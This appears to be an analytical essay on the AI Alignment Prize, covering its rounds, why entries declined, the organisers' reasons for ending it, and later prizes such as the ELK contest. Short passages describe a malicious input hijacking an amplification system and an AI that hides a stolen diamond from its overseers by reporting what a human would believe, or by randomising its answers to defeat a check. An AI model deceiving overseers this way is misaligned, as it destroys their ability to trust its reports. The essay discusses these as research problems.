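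Someone else thought an ideal prize would select for both usefulness and additionality, and that it was worth spending an hour or two working out how. If nobody found a good method, they thought the judges should just reward quality. The original objector agreed that this was hard in general but said that this paper was well past any fuzzy boundary. An organiser answered that the rules drew no such boundary and asked how one might be phrased. The objector did not want an explicit rule either, because of Goodhart's law, and preferred to limit written rules to basic logistics and leave the rest to the judges' discretion. The organiser said that made sense, and the discussion ended without an agreed change.

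After round four, a commenter proposed a way to account for additionality without asking about motives. One prize would aim to raise the field's prestige. Another would run continuously and pay for any work above a certain standard, minus any salary, grants or other prizes the recipient had already received for that work. Those payments would be much easier to check than a claim about what someone would otherwise have done. But salaried researchers would get little from the second prize, and a salary is a poor guide to whether someone will finish a draft. Garrabrant and Kosoy, who gave the best evidence of additional work, were both at MIRI.

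### Whether researchers could count on another round

One commenter under the final results accepted that paying top researchers for work they would have done anyway was, in itself, "burning cash", but defended it as an investment. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, they argued, those people will win the early rounds. Promising newcomers will put in the effort to catch up only once they see that good work reliably earns something, which could take more than a year. Anyone who expected newcomers to beat the best existing work within about six months would have to think that alignment was quite tractable and that many people could make progress on it.

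The commenter therefore wanted organisers to commit in advance to running a prize for a substantial time, so that people would be more willing to start on ideas that take six months to develop. The commenter acknowledged that this would take a lot of money and trust.

The AI Alignment Prize ran for about 14 months from its launch to its last deadline, but the organisers promised only one round at a time. Only the fourth round, at five and a half months, was nearly long enough for a six-month project. When Manheim missed the second deadline, he said he would try to finish in time for round three, "if there is one". This uncertainty about future rounds did not fit well with Christiano's aim of consistent funding.

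So the small amount of additional work that people reported is weak evidence against a longer prize, and it doesn't support one either. Turner's move from a $2,500 second prize to a share of first place looks like the progress the commenter hoped for, but he was trying to get into the field before he won anything.

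## Why entries fell and the organisers stopped

Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize on 20 January 2019, in the post that named the fourth round's winners. They wrote in the *Announcement* that it had "stimulated a lot of good work" during its year-long run, but participation had slowed from round to round and they did not think the prize was worth continuing in its current form. After the first round, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano had written in *From Announcement* that it was a success, with many more entries than they had hoped for.

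Nearly all of the fall in entries came between the second round, which had 37, and the third, which had 12. Only this drop needs explaining, because the changes before and after it are small enough to be chance.

### Fewer entries, more money for each

As entries fell, the average payout per entry rose:

| Round | Average paid per entry | Share of entries that won | Entries per week |
|---|---|---|---|
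| 1 | about $375 | 15% | 4.7 |
| 2 | $405 | 14% | 3.4 |
| 3 | $833 | 17% | 1.1 |
| 4 | $2,000 | 40% | 0.4 |

So having more entrants share the money does not explain why people left. But they could not see these averages when they decided whether to enter. The organisers announced only a minimum, and half of the round-four money was a surprise. The chance of winning was about one in six or seven in each of the first three rounds, so anyone who looked at past results would have seen little improvement in the odds.

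The averages also include both beginners and people like Garrabrant and Kosoy. If most of those who left were beginners, those who stayed faced the same strong competitors as before, and their chances may hardly have changed. A rising average also doesn't mean the money was enough. The LessWrong worker who had not entered thought a winning piece would take about a month, and $833 is poor pay for a month's work.

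Round three drew 12 entries and round four drew 10, but round four was open more than twice as long, so entries per week fell by more than half. The weekly rate probably overstates the decline, because people tend to write to a deadline and each person could win only once per round. The two-thirds drop in entries from round two to round three is harder to explain away, because the organisers had just made entering easier by accepting posts that people had written earlier and for other reasons.

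### What might have put people off

Slepnev thought novelty had attracted many people to the first couple of rounds and then worn off. One reader found this plausible, but thought the last two rounds looked like a reasonable steady state for a prize of this size. In this reader's view, the organisers had received more entries than they expected at the start, which may have set expectations too high.

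Some early entries fit that account. Garrabrant already had an unfinished draft, and Mennen had an idea from the previous summer. A new contest can draw on ideas people have built up over years, while a third round gets mostly ideas they have had since the second.

If novelty was the cause, though, it was the novelty of entering that wore off more than interest in the prize. LessWrong lists readers' votes and comments for each post that opened a round:

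| Post that opened | Points from votes | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 95 | 78 |
| Round 2 | 81 | 68 |
| Round 3 | 64 | 29 |
| Round 4 | 93 | 7 |

Comments fell along with entries, partly because many people entered by commenting, but votes did not fall. Voting takes only a second, so this is weak evidence of continued interest, though plenty of people evidently still saw the posts and approved of them.

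Another commenter thought the early rounds had drawn in about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research. The commenter believed these people then became discouraged because the winning entries seemed more polished and productive than anything they could hope to write. The commenter had felt this way in round two, and would probably have stopped if the prize had been their only motivation. The figure of 30 is the number of entries in the first round minus the number in the last, so it assumes that everyone who left was a beginner of this kind.

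A third person wondered whether people disliked competing with experienced researchers who already had funding. The commenter who had put the prize out of their mind agreed, and had come to feel that submitting was not worth the effort.

Discouragement fits the timing better than the other explanations. The round-two results came out in mid-April 2018, as round three was opening, with a 67-page academic paper in first place. Discouragement is also the only explanation that people offered from their own experience. But only two or three people did so, all of them still reading the site in 2019, and most of those who left never said why.

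### Money, prestige and the chance of levelling off

Slepnev thought entries fell because the prize was small in both money and prestige. The organisers could have offered more money, but he said people usually won't work for a chance of winning money unless the sum is "stupidly large", which would cause other problems. He thought ten times as much might have restored the number of entries, but expected it to attract mostly bad ones. He saw prestige as the real solution, but said it was hard to supply "unless you have a stash of it somewhere".

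A commenter pointed out that this did not explain why participation had declined over time. The prize was small from the beginning, and the organisers doubled the announced minimum after the first round. The commenter also thought nobody had tried offering enough money, and suggested there might be a tipping point where prizes began to work, if together they paid enough, regularly enough, for a productive safety researcher to expect to live on them. The commenter asked Slepnev whether he would count that as a stupidly large sum, and what problems it would cause. He does not seem to have answered.

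Slepnev also predicted that the prize in its current form would keep getting fewer entries. The objection was that four rounds are few data points, and that the decline should not be extended in a straight line. Fewer entries give each entrant a better chance, so the number should settle above zero. Suppose people enter only if the prize pool averages at least $1,000 per entry. A $10,000 pool would then attract ten entries. If two people dropped out, the average would rise to $1,250, giving others a reason to enter.

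Slepnev disagreed, saying that fewer entries make winning less prestigious because beating eight people is less impressive than beating forty. He said prestige was a stronger incentive than the money, since nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. A fall in entries therefore leads to further falls.

Both effects are plausible, and the outcome depends on which is stronger for the people who might enter. Everitt had said that recognition mattered more to him than the money, which supports Slepnev's account. The final drop from 12 to 10 entries fits either account. Another round would have provided more evidence, and the commenter argued that it would have been cheap, since the organisers could cancel at that point if no entry deserved a prize.

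Entry numbers may also not have been the right thing to worry about. The organisers wanted more and better work, and in the last round they paid double what they had promised, so they evidently did not think the work was getting worse.

### Slepnev's reasons and the missing write-up

When the same commenter asked who had made the decision, Slepnev said that he had suggested cancelling and the others had agreed. He said he could not speak for them, but he did not enjoy running something that had stopped growing, however much the cause mattered. He saw the options as cancelling the prize or changing it so that it would grow, and he had no good ideas for changes.

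He still thought the prize was a good way to spend money, and said that its main drawback was the time it took. Someone asked whether he meant the judges' time, his own or the participants'. He does not seem to have replied, but LessWrong's summary describes it as the organisers' time. They had about 100 entries to read over four rounds, and sent private comments to many entrants. They probably stopped because the time felt less worthwhile as the contest shrank. A growing workload cannot be the reason, because there must have been the least to read at the end.

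Slepnev changed his mind about the format while talking to Turner about Turner's spare-time work on whitelisting. Slepnev said he had also got into the field by thinking about it for fun. He concluded from this and other comments that the money would be better spent on bringing more people in than on a prize for the best work. He wrote that beginners need "gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes", and that a fairly flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might suit them better. He thanked Turner for making him realise this and said he would try to talk to people about it.

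Mowshowitz told people to bug him if he had not written up his lessons from the prize within a month, and to keep doing so until he did. One reader sent the first reminder about 12 hours early to show their impatience, and a second was irritated not to have been first. The first reader was also confused that all three people behind the prize had engaged so little with questions and suggestions, and wrote that if alignment is important, finding better ways to fund it should surely be a top priority.

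People reminded Mowshowitz again, and he replied that he had put a reminder in his calendar. Later someone who had looked through his writing since January without finding the post asked whether he had ever published it. He seems not to have done so. Neither he nor Christiano seems to have given separate reasons for ending the prize, so Slepnev's comments are the main account of why it ended. Nobody answered the question of what Christiano would do with the money he was no longer giving away.

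### Other ways to run it

Readers made many suggestions, including accepting nominations so that authors would not have to submit their own work. This would help people who are too modest or too busy to enter, and the judges could reward work whose authors had never heard of the prize. It would do little for discouraged beginners, because nobody is likely to nominate them.

The commenter who wanted people to be able to live on prizes would have dropped the fixed rounds and paid whenever an advance met a certain standard. The proposal for two separate prizes also included continuous payments, with a standard that could be adjusted to the budget and the quality of entries. With continuous payments, nobody would miss a deadline, but people who needed one to finish would lose it, and the judging would never end.

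Someone who had missed the last deadline and was looking forward to the next one suggested the opposite, a contest about every two years. That might make each award more of an event and would allow time for longer projects. A PhD student had also hoped to enter once they had more worth writing up. So a few people still wanted the prize, but less often than the organisers had offered it.

Several people discussed paying mentors. In one version, a newcomer's mentor would get a smaller prize if the entry described substantial help from them. In another, each person could win a flat prize of a few thousand dollars only once, and after that could earn a little less for each prize won by someone they mentored. This would give past winners a reason to bring in new people instead of competing with them. The person who proposed it worried that entrants could cheat by adding a friend's name.

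A more basic objection was that senior researchers are the scarcest resource in the field. Mentoring takes time from their research and from evaluating grants, and paying them more does not give them more time. The commenter who raised this suggested that mentors take on teams instead of individuals, that beginners help one another, and that people from other fields teach general research skills.

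Another reader thought that most people with the capacity to mentor were already doing it. But one commenter, evidently Kosoy, said she could spare perhaps four hours a week and did not know how to advertise this. She asked whether she should write a post offering to mentor, and two readers told her to go ahead. At least some of the shortage was a failure to put people in touch, which is much easier to fix than a lack of mentors.

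### What later prizes did differently

No commenter on the closing announcement seems to have suggested asking a narrower question, although Christiano had already tried it. In March 2018, while round two was open, he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his own approach, iterated amplification, was doomed (*Prize for probable problems*, Christiano, 2018). He accepted previously published work and did not promise that his decisions would be defensible.

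Dai won $5,000 for a post, and the discussion around it, on whether an AI can learn corrigibility in small pieces. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for one point in a comment. Part of Christiano's scheme splits up a question so that no single component sees enough to be manipulated. Langlois argued that a malicious input might still make the whole system run whatever computation an attacker wanted. William_S won $2,000 for clearly explaining a known difficulty.

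Christiano said the process had helped clarify his own thinking. He was both the judge and the person who needed the answers, so reading the entries was part of his research and not only a burden. A good comment also takes much less than a month to write.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano had founded, ran a much larger contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK is the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows, including things that people cannot check. The centre's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived the counterexamples it had listed.

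In one of these, a camera watches a diamond. A thief could take the diamond and feed the camera a fake picture. An AI that predicts the video might know this but still report what a person watching the video would believe when asked about the diamond. Some entrants proposed rewarding answers that vary more, because an honest AI's answer would depend on whether the diamond was there, even when the video looked the same. The centre replied that a dishonest AI could vary its answers at random. It had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this type received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each.

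*Consider trying the ELK contest* recommended the contest to newcomers because it needed little background and entrants had to make only one move in a game, with earlier moves as examples. They could also ask naive questions about the rules. This was close to the gradual start that Slepnev thought beginners needed, though it took place within a competition.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. It paid about $1,390 per proposal, less than the alignment prize did in its last round, and 16% of proposals won a full prize, about the same share as in the alignment prize's first three rounds. So the contest attracted almost twenty times as many entries as round four without offering better average odds or more money per entry. However, its largest possible award was much bigger, and the field had also grown by 2022.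 The figures don't show how much of the increase in entries came from those two changes and how much came from a clearer question.

The contest is also the nearest thing to a test of Slepnev's guess that offering ten times the money would attract mostly bad entries. The centre was surprised by how many entries it received and how good they were, though most explored approaches its researchers had already considered. Judging took up time much as Slepnev had described. Even with a stated criterion, the judges made many fuzzy calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest and said they had no time to correct their mistakes.

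Later that year a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, spent about 16 hours on whether a far larger prize, of tens of millions of dollars or more, would be worthwhile. The study agreed with Slepnev that money does not readily buy prestige, and suggested recruiting prominent mathematicians as sponsors instead. Its rough arithmetic starts from a guess that the Millennium Prizes, seven awards of $1 million for famous mathematical problems, had drawn 7 million hours of research. If an alignment prize drew a fortieth as much:

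7,000,000 / 40 = 175,000 hours

$1 billion / 175,000 hours ≈ $5,700 per hour

$100 million / 175,000 hours ≈ $570 per hour

The researcher doubted that the larger sum would attract many more entries. They also came to doubt the Millennium Prizes as a baseline, because those prizes have a standing among mathematicians that an alignment prize would lack. They thought the main obstacle was finding a question that outsiders could work on and whose solution people would recognise. They quoted a colleague who suspected that people strongly motivated by money may not be the best researchers, a version of Slepnev's worry about bad entries.

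In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), Oscar Delaney argued that prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, judges can easily verify a solution and publicity adds to the reward. The AI Alignment Prize met these conditions poorly. Three people won more than half the money, the judging was subjective, and Slepnev himself thought there was little prestige to offer. Delaney doubts that a solution to alignment can be specified in enough detail for a technical prize, and prefers targets such as hardware for verifying how data centres use their chips. A regular prize for the best alignment paper would be possible, but Delaney thinks judging it may not be the best use of experts' time.

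Delaney also notes that some people are too poor or too averse to risk to work now for a possible prize later, and suggests combining prizes with money up front. Slepnev had reached the same conclusion about beginners. Delaney adds that advanced AI could eventually help with the judging, which would reduce what Slepnev considered the largest burden.

A reader of the essay proposed a fund that would meet the 2019 request for a long commitment. For each of ten years, ten successive juries would each award $10 million to whoever had done the most that year to make things go well, for a total of $1 billion over two decades. Later juries could see which work had lasted, but someone would have to persuade a hundred juries to read the work.
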